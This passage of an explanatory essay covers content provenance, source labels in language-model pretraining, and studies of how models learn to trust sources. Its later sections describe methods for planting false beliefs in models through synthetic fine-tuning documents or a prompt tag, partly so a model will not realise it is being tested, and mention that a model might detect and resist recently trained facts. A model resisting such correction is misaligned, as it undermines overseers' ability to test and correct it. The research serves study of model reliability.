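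Whatever C2PA intends, signed and unsigned pages will form two tiers if a search engine or an AI developer ranks signed pages higher. The specification is free to use, and small organisations can buy products that support it, but Aldham's water department would have to know it needed one. A language model that learned to favour signed pages might then rely on a signed page of rumours over the town's own unsigned notice.

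### Comparison with the archival tests

Content credentials are most useful for proving integrity. A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, and readers don't have to trust everyone who has held the file, as they would with continuous custody. The test is stricter than MacNeil's standard because the hash won't match after even a harmless change of format.

Content credentials do less well on identity. A time-stamp gives the latest possible date of signing, and the certificate identifies the signing product. The author, the addressee and the matter concerned appear only if someone adds them. Ingredients link a file to its earlier versions and parts, but they don't by themselves connect the Aldham notice to the rest of the water department's files.

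C2PA states that provenance alone can't show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". The credential does give some help with archival reliability, which is separate from accuracy. A conforming camera follows a controlled procedure when it records its model and the time, so those statements deserve some confidence. The certificate doesn't indicate whether Aldham had any procedure for deciding that its water was safe.

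Archives could use the format for their own holdings. C2PA allows an archive to store a manifest separately when it doesn't want to alter an existing file. The signature would protect the archive's digital copy from the day it was signed. But if the UK National Archives had scanned and signed its files in 2004, the forged wartime letters among them would have received valid credentials too.

Archives also keep records for longer than certificates last. An archive can add new time-stamps before the old certificates expire, and C2PA compares this to the archival level in European standards for electronic signatures. But a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the signature methods that C2PA now permits. C2PA plans to add ML-DSA, a method designed to resist such computers, once common cryptographic software supports it reliably.

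## What happens when source labels are added to pretraining

The simplest way to use a web address or a checked credential in pretraining is to add it as a line of text at the top of the document. Researchers call this metadata conditioning. They have tried it mostly with web addresses, which are free, and mostly to make models learn faster. Few of their tests check whether it also makes a model's answers more trustworthy.

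### How the training works

Without a label, a model has to infer from the text itself what kind of source it is reading. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this as an equation, with a collection that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit as their example:

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = Σ p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × p(c | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the next token, x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it, and the sum is over all possible sources c. In effect, the model averages the predictions it would make for each source, weighted by how likely that source is given the earlier tokens.

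Suppose a document begins "Tap water in Aldham is" and the next word is "safe", which has a probability of 0.6 on the town's website and 0.1 on a local complaints forum. A model that assigns equal probability to the two sources gives "safe" a probability of 0.35, and its penalty, −log p, is 1.05. If the town's web address is at the top of the document, the model can give "safe" a probability of 0.6, and the penalty falls to 0.51.

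Metadata conditioning keeps the ordinary pretraining penalty but adds the label to what the model reads:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

L is the loss for one document, θ stands for the model's weights, c is now the label, and the sum runs over the document's tokens but skips the label's. Training adjusts θ to lower L, so the model learns to use the label wherever it helps predict the text. As in ordinary pretraining, the loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true. The address of a rumour site also lowers the loss if it helps the model predict rumours.

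Researchers at Princeton introduced the best-known version, MeCo, in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They labelled each text with its domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, and left the label's tokens out of the loss because including them had slightly lowered test scores in early trials. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes labelling each text with its content type, language, domain and source. The model's developers at first trained it to predict the label, c, as well, which adds −log p(c) to the loss. They later dropped that term, hypothesizing that the model had by then learned to use the labels.

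Most users will ask questions without a source label, so the model must also be trained on unlabelled text. MeCo uses labelled documents for the first 90 percent of training and unlabelled documents for the last 10 percent, which is called the cooldown. On ten tests without labels, a model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3 percent, compared with 55.7 percent for a standard model. Mixing labelled and unlabelled text in the same proportions throughout training gave 56.4 percent, and saving the unlabelled text for last gave 56.7 percent.

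### What MeCo gained

The main experiment trained models with 1.6 billion weights on 160 billion tokens from the DCLM web collection. MeCo averaged 56.7 percent on ten tests of school science, common sense and general knowledge. This matched the average of a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens, with a third less text.

The average rose in all six pairs of models that differed in size or training text. One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, is more relevant to trustworthiness than the others because its questions invite common misconceptions. Its results were mixed:

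| Weights | Training text | Average, standard → MeCo (%) | TruthfulQA, standard → MeCo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 51.5 → 51.7 | 39.2 → 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 55.7 → 56.7 | 35.2 → 38.5 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 59.2 → 59.8 | 38.1 → 36.4 |
| 8 billion | DCLM (80 billion tokens) | 57.8 → 58.4 | 35.2 → 35.0 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 53.2 → 54.0 | 36.7 → 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 50.5 → 51.6 | 32.0 → 39.5 |

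TruthfulQA scores rose for models with 1.6 billion parameters on all three collections and fell at all other sizes. If the labels had taught the models to discount unreliable sites, the larger models should have improved too.

The size of the average gain is also uncertain. The researchers trained each model only once. When they repeated the last tenth of one standard run on different text, the average varied by about 0.1 points, but repeating the whole run would probably produce more variation. Half of the one-point gain in the main experiment came from one science test, OpenBookQA, on which the standard model's score ranged from 43.8 to 50.2 percent during training. The direction of the effect is more certain, since all six averages rose.

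### Why scrambled addresses work just as well

To find out what the model was getting from the labels, the Princeton researchers replaced every domain with a random string, such as 7dsjuj3a-olp0. All pages from the same site got the same string. The average was again 56.7 percent.

A scrambled label marks which documents belong together, but not whether their address belongs to a government or an encyclopedia. The grouping helps because pages from one site tend to share a style, subject and format, and a model that recognises the group can predict the text better. The groups don't have to be sources. With short topic labels written by another language model, such as "technology leader biography", the average was 56.6 percent.

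The researchers offered two tentative explanations. The model may learn to give more weight to groups with a lot of useful text, or it may organise what it learns better without knowing which groups are good. The first would be a little closer to judging sources, and the scrambled labels don't rule it out, because a model could learn from the pages themselves that one string marks careful writing. But grouping is enough to explain the faster learning, so the higher scores are not evidence that the model trusts good sources more than bad ones.

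Grouping by site is a much weaker version of the archival rule of keeping each creator's records together, because a shared label doesn't show that the Aldham notice replaced the April warning. Labels for small sites still seem worth keeping. When the researchers kept labels for only the 2 percent of domains with the most documents and marked the rest "unknown", the model did not match MeCo's usual score.

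### Which labels speed up learning

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared several kinds of label by training models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They labelled 90 percent of the text and mixed in the unlabelled 10 percent throughout. With full web addresses as labels, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the standard model's final score. By the end of training, it averaged 47.8 percent on nine tests, compared with 46.7 percent for the standard model.

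That result holds when the prompt contains five solved examples before the question. With no examples, the scores were nearly the same, at 46.9 and 46.7 percent. The researchers also trained a model by the MeCo recipe and found no gain over standard training. They suggest that differences in the training text, model or test software could be responsible. Two laboratories have therefore found a benefit from adding addresses, but MeCo's recipe of domains plus a cooldown has so far worked in only one of them.

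Two other labels, a quality score from 0 to 5 and one of 576 combinations of topic and format, did not speed up learning. Adding the quality score to the address cancelled the address's benefit.

In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that these labels had been too coarse. Models trained with either a two-digit quality score or the address matched the standard model's final result after 60 billion tokens, and a model trained with free-form topics matched it after 80 billion. Combining the address with the finer score sped up early training, but the advantage disappeared by the end. The score is a classifier's estimate of how educational a page is, and the classifier was trained on another model's ratings, so a well-written page of false claims could score highly.

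The follow-up also tested parts of the address separately:

| Label | Average of nine tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| "https://" only | 46.6 |
| Path only (what follows the domain) | 46.9 |
| Domain only | 47.2 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Five meaningless tokens, the same on every document | 47.1 |

The path in a URL often summarises the page. A URL ending in "boil-notice-lifted" reveals much of the content of the Aldham notice, and the model can lower its loss by copying those words. An archivist would call the path a title rather than provenance. The domain is closer to a real source label, and it produced half of the gain on its own.

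In the last row, the five tokens contained no information about any document, yet the model improved somewhat. Fan and colleagues examined how strongly the model drew on each token while reading and found different patterns for good and bad writing. The model had apparently used the blank tokens to sort documents by quality without labels.

Developers can also put the label at the end, where it can't help the model predict the text. Fan and colleagues kept the label in the loss, which became −log p(x) − log p(c | x), where x is the whole document and c is the label. The second term trains the model to predict the label from the document. Free-form topics in this position saved about 20 percent of the training text. Web addresses barely helped, with an average of 46.8 percent. Other researchers have put document identifiers at the end so that a model can cite its training text.

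Some evidence suggests that addresses affect what a model represents internally. The researchers trained small classifiers to read properties of a document from a model's internal activity. When the model had been trained with addresses, the classifiers could more easily identify which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written an article and how educational a page was. A model could use such distinctions to judge claims, but these results don't show that it does.

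### Long prompts and short ones

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied why labels would help only when the prompt includes examples. They used artificial languages, which let them control exactly what a label revealed. They generated strings of symbols from grammars with five levels of rules. Each level had two alternative sets of rules, giving 2⁵ = 32 grammars. A full label had five parts, one for each level. During training, half of the strings had a label and half had blanks in its place.

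The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a string, without a label, and checked whether it completed the string grammatically. The table gives the percentage of correct completions.

| Parts of the label shown in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| 1 | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
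| 5 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

Detailed labels made results much worse on five-token prompts. On prompts of 25 tokens or more, partial labels improved results by a few points, while full labels made no clear difference.

The equation from *Steerable by Design* helps explain this. To continue an unlabelled prompt, a model must infer the source, p(c | text so far), and predict what that source would write next. A label in training makes the prediction easier to learn but removes the need to infer the source, so the model gets less practice at doing so. A long prompt contains so many clues that this hardly matters, but after a short one, the model fails to identify the grammar. Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this by testing whether a classifier could read the label from the models' internal activity. After five tokens, it did no better than chance on models trained with three or five parts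 of the label.

The average loss on unlabelled text was the same for every model, so it showed none of this. When the researchers supplied the label at test time, the loss fell substantially.

Real language is easier for a model than these grammars, since even a short question has a recognisable topic and style. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that addresses neither helped nor harmed performance on questions without examples. But people usually ask a chatbot a question without giving it five solved examples first, so the published speed-ups probably overstate the benefit they would notice. The Princeton researchers did not study how labels interact with the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

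### News from different countries

A label could improve answers more directly by indicating where or when a fact applies. *MAPLE* tested this with news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent. The main models had 1 or 3 billion weights and were trained on 41.9 billion tokens.

The researchers wrote 1,700 multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which body publishes the census, and asked each question about two countries. A model passed if its preference moved towards the right answer for both countries. Every prompt named the country, so the models differed only in whether they had seen labels in training.

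Labels in training raised the pass rate from 6.04 to 7.78 percent for the smaller model and from 21.36 to 24.13 percent for the larger one. The comparison is well controlled and is better evidence of a useful effect on answers than a general test average. But the effect is small, since even the best model failed about three-quarters of the pairs, and tripling the model's size helped far more than the labels did. *MAPLE* also reports a 9.2-point gain in accuracy for the larger model, but that figure compares a model with labels in both training and the prompt to one with neither. Much of the gain could come from naming the country in the prompt.

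Most of the labels' effect came from the web address, and adding country and continent made little difference. About 43 percent of the addresses contained a country code, such as ".uk". Labels couldn't make up for missing articles, since leaving out one continent's news made predictions for that continent worse with or without labels.

A model trained with labels can also do worse when they are missing or wrong. The researchers compared one pair of models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty per token, so lower is better. The model trained with labels scored 9.33 when it had them and 10.45 when it didn't, while the model trained without labels scored 9.97 on the unlabelled text. As the researchers gave more of the questions a false address and country, the label-trained model's accuracy fell, while the scores of a model that used no labels hardly changed. A developer who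 adds addresses to a prompt therefore needs to be confident that they are right.

### Choosing a label at answer time

A user can also put a label in front of a question to influence the answer. With an address suited to each test, MeCo's average rose from 56.7 to 57.2 percent, while the standard model's rose by 0.1 points. In a separate test of common sense, without solved examples, the MeCo model scored 54.7 percent with no label, 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9 with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. Starting with Wikipedia's address also made the model's free writing several times less toxic, according to an automatic classifier.

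These tests were multiple choice, and the model picked the right option more often with the labels, so they changed more than style. But most of the addresses in the first experiment were invented, such as factquizmaster.com, so the model can't have learned that those sites were reliable. More likely, words like "fact" and "quiz" led the model to predict quiz questions followed by correct answers.

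*KoCo* (2026) reports a similar experiment on TruthfulQA with labels that describe a text's source, content and stability. Compared with no label, a label for noisy social media lowered the score to about 35 percent, and labels for reliable sources raised it. This is the clearest sign that a model can learn which kinds of source repeat misconceptions. The effect is still hard to attribute to the source alone, because the reliable labels also described the content as instructional.

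Fan and colleagues showed how to strengthen a label's influence. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a raw score, which it then converts into a probability. They computed the scores twice, without the label (s₀) and with it (s₁), and exaggerated the difference:

s = s₀ + γ(s₁ − s₀)

The label has no effect when γ is 0, its normal effect when γ is 1, and a stronger effect when γ is higher. Another language model gave higher ratings to continuations of health and history prompts when γ was 1.5. The ratings combined correctness with coherence and relevance, so they can't separate more accurate answers from more polished ones.

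With a fashion blog's label and γ set to 4, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because he wore too much jewellery. With the address of a medical news site, it wrote that insulin and X-rays were discovered in Paris, though insulin was discovered in Toronto and X-rays in Würzburg. Although the site covers medicine seriously, its address made the answer more medical without making it true.

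In each case, the model uses the label to predict what kind of text comes next. That improves accuracy when such text usually contains the right answer and the model has learned it. If the model wasn't trained on Aldham's notice about its water, someone who types the town's web address before a question about the water will still get an answer that reads like something the town might publish but isn't based on any record.

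Source labels would be more useful if a model learned from them during training which claims to accept, and then gave the better-supported answer to a question with no label. Neither MeCo nor the web-address studies tested this by training a model on conflicting claims from good and bad sources. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studied false facts planted through fine-tuning, gives some reason to doubt that models would learn this, because the apparent credibility of the documents had little effect on how well the models absorbed the facts.

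## Whether training can teach a model to believe reliable sources more

Krasheninnikov et al. (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model on statements from two artificial sources, one reliable and one unreliable, and then tested what it learned from new statements by each. The model could discover which source was reliable only from how well each source's statements agreed with the rest of its training text. After this training, it internalized new statements from the reliable source more, even when nothing in the text confirmed them. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because ordinary training changed how the model learns.

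### The experiment with tags and aliases

The researchers replaced the names of famous people with aliases, random strings such as "xyz". A definition links an alias to a person and begins with a tag, another random string that stands for a source. The model has no prior knowledge of these strings, so any difference in how it treats two tags must come from the training. In this example, "qwerty" is the reliable tag and "zxcvbn" is the unreliable one.

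| Stage | Definition in the training text | Questions and answers in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | They fit Cleopatra: xyz was a queen |
| 1 | zxcvbn abc Socrates | They don't fit Socrates: abc lived in the UK |
| 2 | qwerty bgn Darwin | None |
| 2 | zxcvbn qwe Curie | None |

In the first stage, each definition and each question is a separate training example, so the model never reads them together. To predict that xyz was a queen, it has to use what it learned about xyz from another example. Definitions tagged "qwerty" help with such predictions, unlike those tagged "zxcvbn".

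The second stage contains only definitions, all of new people. Treating the two tags differently would not lower the training penalty, since there are no questions to answer. The researchers then ask about the new aliases without the tags. If the model has internalized both definitions, it should answer that bgn and qwe were scientists. In the paper's illustration, it gets bgn right but answers that qwe was a king.

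The main runs used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. In the first stage, 1,000 people had a reliable definition and 1,000 an unreliable one, and the researchers kept back one question per person for testing. In the second stage, each tag introduced 320 new people. The researchers ran everything 20 times with different random seeds, so each run had new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people.

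After the first stage, the model did better on the test questions when a person had a reliable definition than when they had none. It did slightly worse with an unreliable definition than with none, so it had absorbed some false definitions even though they made its predictions worse. After the second stage, it answered more questions correctly about people introduced by the reliable tag than about people introduced by the unreliable one. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the person's name, as in "What is the name of bgn?", though the model got fewer of those questions right overall.

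The model's loss on the definitions was almost identical for the two tags, so it had learned to predict both kinds of sentence equally well. The only difference was how much it used each kind to answer questions. Because the test questions contained no tags, this difference must lie in the model's stored knowledge. Someone who labels training text with its source would hope for this effect.

The researchers also introduced 320 people in the second stage with a tag the model had never seen. On the question about names, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. This doesn't fit the other results, and the researchers say they can't explain it. On that test, the first stage seems to have taught the model to discount the unreliable tag without giving the reliable one any advantage over an unknown source. When the researchers mixed both stages into a single round of training,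 the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. Pretraining also mixes its sources, so the single round may be a better guide to pretraining, but its results are harder to interpret because the two sets of text can affect each other.

### What strengthens and weakens the effect

Real sources are right only some of the time. To imitate this, the researchers varied α, the share of reliable-tag definitions that fitted the answers. The same share of unreliable-tag definitions didn't fit. At α = 0.5, the tags carried no information and the model ignored them. As α rose, the model increasingly favored definitions with the reliable tag. At α = 0.95, it internalized wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than right definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions contradicted the wrong ones and supported the right ones. A model that learns to rely on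 a good source will also pick up that source's mistakes, and it may discount a correct page on a poor site.

The effect became noticeable in models with 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. This may be partly because the test requires background knowledge. A small model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that a definition is wrong. The effect also appeared in larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 with 7 billion weights.

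On the questions about names, the effect appeared only when the person came last in the definition, after the alias. Other researchers have found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Training on "Aldham's water engineer is Ellen Marsh" might therefore not help a model answer "Who is Ellen Marsh?", even if the source is reliable.

Implicit meta-learning weakened as the researchers averaged over larger batches of text before each weight update, and it practically vanished when one batch held almost all the data. The models' overall accuracy also fell, so it isn't clear that batch size affects implicit meta-learning in particular.

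The researchers repeated the experiment with questions about films and books, and with an image-recognition model. They also trained a very small language model from scratch, using numbers in place of people. The effect in this small model was weak but statistically clear over 50 runs. When they trained it on more questions about each alias, it answered nearly all the test questions correctly, and the definitions no longer made a difference. A source label may therefore matter most for facts that are rare in the training text.

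*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a related effect in models fine-tuned on conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots, each attributed to one of two news sources. The training text also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with only one of the two. In every condition, the models learned to recall the description from the source that the unattributed text supported, though the test did not require them to act on it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also mention a 2024 study by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which a fixed string at the top of useful documents helped a model answer questions about them. "Useful" there meant that many documents covered the same subject.

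Models may also pick up less obvious signs of reliability. *Formality is Favored* (2024) notes that novels often contradict other text, so a model might learn to take less from anything written like a novel. The study fine-tuned models on conflicting facts written in different styles, with and without spelling mistakes, and found that they preferred the facts written in a formal style.

In all these experiments, a reliable source is one that agrees with other training text. Archival reliability depends instead on how a record was made, so the two standards can conflict. A model that learns from agreement will favour a widely repeated rumour over a single laboratory report. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could poison a model in this way, by accident or by design. They also note that they used only toy datasets and that the effect still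 needs to be reproduced with the kind of data used to train real models.

### Two proposed mechanisms

The researchers' first proposal, gradient alignment, concerns the adjustments that training makes. The gradient of a piece of text is the direction in which changing the weights would raise its penalty fastest, and training takes a small step the opposite way. Suppose a definition has gradient g_d, a question about the same person has gradient g_q, and the step has size η. Training on the definition then changes the penalty on the question by approximately

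−η (g_d · g_q)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition without getting better at answering the question.

According to this proposal, the first stage of training aligns the gradients of reliable-tag definitions with those of the matching questions, and the alignment carries over to new definitions with the same tag. The researchers tested this on a model that had completed only the first stage, using people who had not appeared in its training. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. On average it was higher for the reliable tag, as predicted. The result for batch size is also consistent with the proposal, because training in small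 batches is known to favour weights at which the gradients of different examples point in similar directions. The researchers conclude that alignment is probably part of the mechanism, but they don't know what causes the alignment.

The second proposal is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions differently depending on their tag, and learn in the first stage to look up only those with the reliable tag. It would then store new definitions in the same places as the old ones. If the model checked the tag when answering, its internal activity should show which tag had introduced an alias. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the tag from this activity. With the standard word order, the probe did no better than guessing. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag, but implicit meta-learning occurred with both orders.

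In a July 2024 blog post that shares the paper's title, Krasheninnikov therefore calls selective retrieval wrong or incomplete as stated. A failed probe is only moderate evidence, since the information could be present in a form that a simple classifier can't read. If the result holds, it limits what training on source labels can do for a reader, because the source would influence what the model believes but the model would have no usable record of it when answering.

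A simpler interpretation is that the model learns what the tags mean, roughly "is" and "is not". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a more general version, in which the model infers how reliable each source is because that best explains the text it has seen. Krasheninnikov objects that knowing what a tag means would help a model interpret a sentence in front of it, but doesn't explain why the model's weights would change differently depending on the tag. The researchers tested the idea by skipping the first stage and using the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model internalized the "is" statements better when they asked for names, but not when they asked about attributes such as a person's country. The ordinary meaning of the words had some effect, but less than the first stage produced with random strings.

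### Traces of when a model learned a fact

Krasheninnikov's doctoral thesis, *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), covers implicit meta-learning and the finding that a model's internal activity shows roughly when in training it learned a fact. The thesis treats both as cases of a model using metadata about its own training.

In the second experiment, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025, *Fresh in memory*) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions about aliases, one set after another, covering 16,000 people in all. A linear probe could then tell aliases from the first and last sets apart with more than 90 percent accuracy, including aliases the probe had not been trained on. After further fine-tuning, the model itself could name an alias's training stage about 80 percent of the time.

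The signal is an imperfect record of when the model was trained on each set. Retraining on an old set moved that set to the recent end, and so did training on a set for longer. After 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Knowing when a model learned each document would help in a case like Aldham's two notices if the model had learned them in the order the town published them. But developers normally mix old and new documents in pretraining, so the model may well be trained on the April warning after the May notice that replaced it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed their six sets from the start, the probes did no better than chance. To use the signal, a developer would have to train on documents in date order. The thesis focuses more on another consequence, that a model might detect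 and resist facts someone has recently trained into it.

### Documents marked as false

Models can learn to discount a random string, but experiments in *Believe It or Not* suggest that an explicit warning works less well. The researchers planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They counted a model as believing a fact if it acted on it, for example by writing a recipe with the wrong oven temperature.

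The false claims ranged from egregious ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, to plausible ones, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The plausible ones also included false accounts of recent events.

The researchers then put a disclaimer at the top of every document. One version said that someone had inserted the document into the models' training data "to make them believe something false". A longer version also summarised the false claims and said which parts were wrong. Both versions weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. A more conspicuous warning, that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan", did no better. When asked directly whether such documents could be trusted, the models easily identified the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false. Either the models don't use this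 ability during training, or they use it and their weights change anyway.

An instruction to pretend was more effective. The researchers fine-tuned the model on conversations that each began with a prompt describing the facts as false and telling the model to act as if they were true. With the prompt removed, the model did not believe the facts, whether plausible or egregious. The researchers think the training changed a role the model can play but did not change its normal answers. The same kind of instruction worked less well at the top of ordinary documents.

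The small effect of apparent credibility mentioned earlier came from a similar test. Whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on certain tests, but the rewritten documents were also more generic, so the cause is uncertain. Along with *Formality is Favored*, these results suggest that a document's style may affect a model more than the names in it.

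The UK National Archives keeps the forgeries in a separate, labelled series, which protects human readers, but a label at the top of a document may not protect a model trained on it. A single labelled forgery is probably harmless, since models usually came to believe false facts only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Thousands of copies of a rumour, each with a fact-checker's warning at the top, might do more damage.

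### Facts in a prompt tag

Developers sometimes want a model to believe something false, for instance to find out how it behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. Planting beliefs one at a time takes a new round of fine-tuning for each. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any statement placed inside a particular tag in its prompt.

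Sutradhar and Roger had a language model write about 10,000 false facts and, for each one, a set of documents that assumed it was true. During fine-tuning, each document followed a prompt with its fact inside a tag, and the loss covered only the document. The tag's contents therefore always helped the model predict the document. They then put new facts in the tag and asked the fine-tuned model about them.

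Before training, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, acted on such a fact at a rate of 0.09 on simple questions. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000, so each tenfold increase beyond the first hundred added about 0.1. These test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. The model did less well on false claims from two public datasets.

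A model can act on a fact without believing it. Some answers used the fact but named the prompt as its source, and Sutradhar and Roger counted these as failures because they wanted the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. Counted this way, the rate was about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the facts at a rate of about 0.9, but did so without mentioning the prompt at a rate of no more than 0.2. It was mostly following the tag as it would an instruction. Naming the prompt is more useful to a reader who wants to check an answer, because it shows where the claim came from.

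In two tests, the specially trained model also gave up these beliefs more easily than models fine-tuned on the particular fact. In one, a simulated user twice objected that reliable references contradicted the model's answer, and the researchers counted the belief only if the model still asserted it at the end. In the other, the question assumed the truth. The specially trained model did better on both tests than the original model with the same prompt.

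The tag worked although nearly everything in it was false. Sutradhar and Roger included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. But the model had reason to learn only that the following document would agree with the tag, not that the tag was accurate. If a model learned to rely on a "verified" label in the same way, the label would work equally well for a forger who could write it.

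### Why the results may differ

Random tags changed what a model internalized, while plain warnings mostly didn't. One possible explanation is that a label affects learning only if it has helped the model predict other text. Krasheninnikov's tags had done so for 2,000 people before the second stage began, and the tag in Sutradhar and Roger's prompts did so in every training document. The disclaimers had not, because they appeared only on documents that agreed with one another, and no other fine-tuning text showed that claims under such a disclaimer were wrong. None of the three studies tested this explanation, but the weak effect of "is" and "is not" without a first stage gives it some support.

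Other differences between the experiments could also be responsible:

- Krasheninnikov's model read each new definition ten times, while Llama read 40,000 documents about a single fact. So much repetition may overwhelm any label.
- The tag experiment compared two sources and found a small gap. The model partly believed the unreliable source too. If the disclaimers lowered belief by a similar amount, the change might not show among facts that the model already believed almost completely.
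- The models differed in size by a factor of 25, and in the prompt study the fact itself was in front of the model when it answered.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying how a warning is used in training before testing its effect. Researchers would divide copies of one model into groups and train them all on the same invented facts, but place the warning differently for each group. They would then train every group on documents that present new, plausible false claims. Half of these documents would carry the warning, and no other text would contradict the claims. The test questions would contain no warnings.

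| Where the warning appears in the first stage | Effect on belief in the new facts, if the hypothesis is right |
|---|---|
| Only on documents that other training text contradicts | Lowers it |
| On documents chosen at random | Little or none |
| Nowhere | Little or none, as with the disclaimers |
| Only on documents that other training text confirms | Raises it |

The researchers should vary the number of documents per fact from ten to 10,000. If the warning lowers belief when there are few documents, even in the group that had never seen it before, repetition explains the failure of the disclaimers better than the hypothesis does. They should also repeat the experiment with a random string in place of the warning, to measure how much the wording matters, and with a label that no group has seen, because of the odd result with the new tag. The last row of the table is the most demanding test,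 because the warning's meaning and its history predict opposite results. If its history matters more, those models should believe documents marked as false more than unmarked ones.

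## How well current models weigh the sources they read

A retrieval system can show a model the source of every document in its prompt. The model then doesn't need to have learned anything about those documents in training, but it still has to tell good sources from bad ones and give the good ones more weight. Results on whether models do this seem to conflict. In one large benchmark, models hardly responded to a source's reliability, while in other studies they consistently favoured the same sources.

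### Learn2Discern

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduced Learn2Discern, a benchmark of 4,248 questions with numerical answers. Some questions come from trivia tests and real web searches. Others ask for figures that a model is unlikely to have memorised, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973.

Each trial has three steps:

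1. The model answers the question from its stored knowledge. Call this answer P₁.
2. The researchers multiply the true answer, T, by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3 to make a claim, C. They tell the model that a named news outlet said the answer is C, and ask what it thinks now.
3. The model gives a second answer, P₂.

The 132 outlets are real and evenly divided among the six combinations of three popularity levels and two reliability levels. Their reliability scores combine several established news-site ratings, which broadly agree with one another.

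The researchers proposed three axioms for how a model should behave, each with its own measure:

- A model should change its answer more for a more reliable source. The size of the change is Δ = |P₁ − P₂|, and source discernment is the Spearman rank correlation between Δ and the source's reliability. It is 1 if the changes always grow with reliability and 0 if the two are unrelated.
- A model should change its answer more when the claim is closer to the truth than its first answer was. The possible improvement is I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|, and truth discernment is the rank correlation between Δ and I.
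- A model that is already right should keep its answer when a source contradicts it. Correct defence is the share of such cases in which it does.

Suppose the true answer is 20, the model first answers 30, a newspaper reports 40, and the model changes its answer to 36. Then Δ is 6 and I is 10 − 20 = −10, so the model should not have moved towards the newspaper's figure. Source discernment depends on whether the model would have moved less if a worse newspaper had made the same claim.

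In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, most agreed with each axiom and said they would trust a model less if it broke one.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 0.53 |
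| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. Larger and newer models were better than smaller and older ones at truth discernment and correct defence, but no better at source discernment. The newest model tested was GPT-5, released in 2025, so later models may behave differently.

A low correlation could partly reflect differences in scale between questions, because a change of 5 is large for a percentage and tiny for a national income. The researchers therefore compared pairs of trials with the same question and multiplier. The more reliable outlet produced the larger change 51 to 52 percent of the time, with ties counted as half. A model that ignored every outlet would score exactly 50 percent, and so would one that copied every outlet, because all its comparisons would be ties.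 The result therefore shows that reliability made little difference, but not that the models changed their answers at random.

Across all the models, the size of the change correlated slightly more with an outlet's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03). Both correlations are very small, and the larger one accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in ranks.

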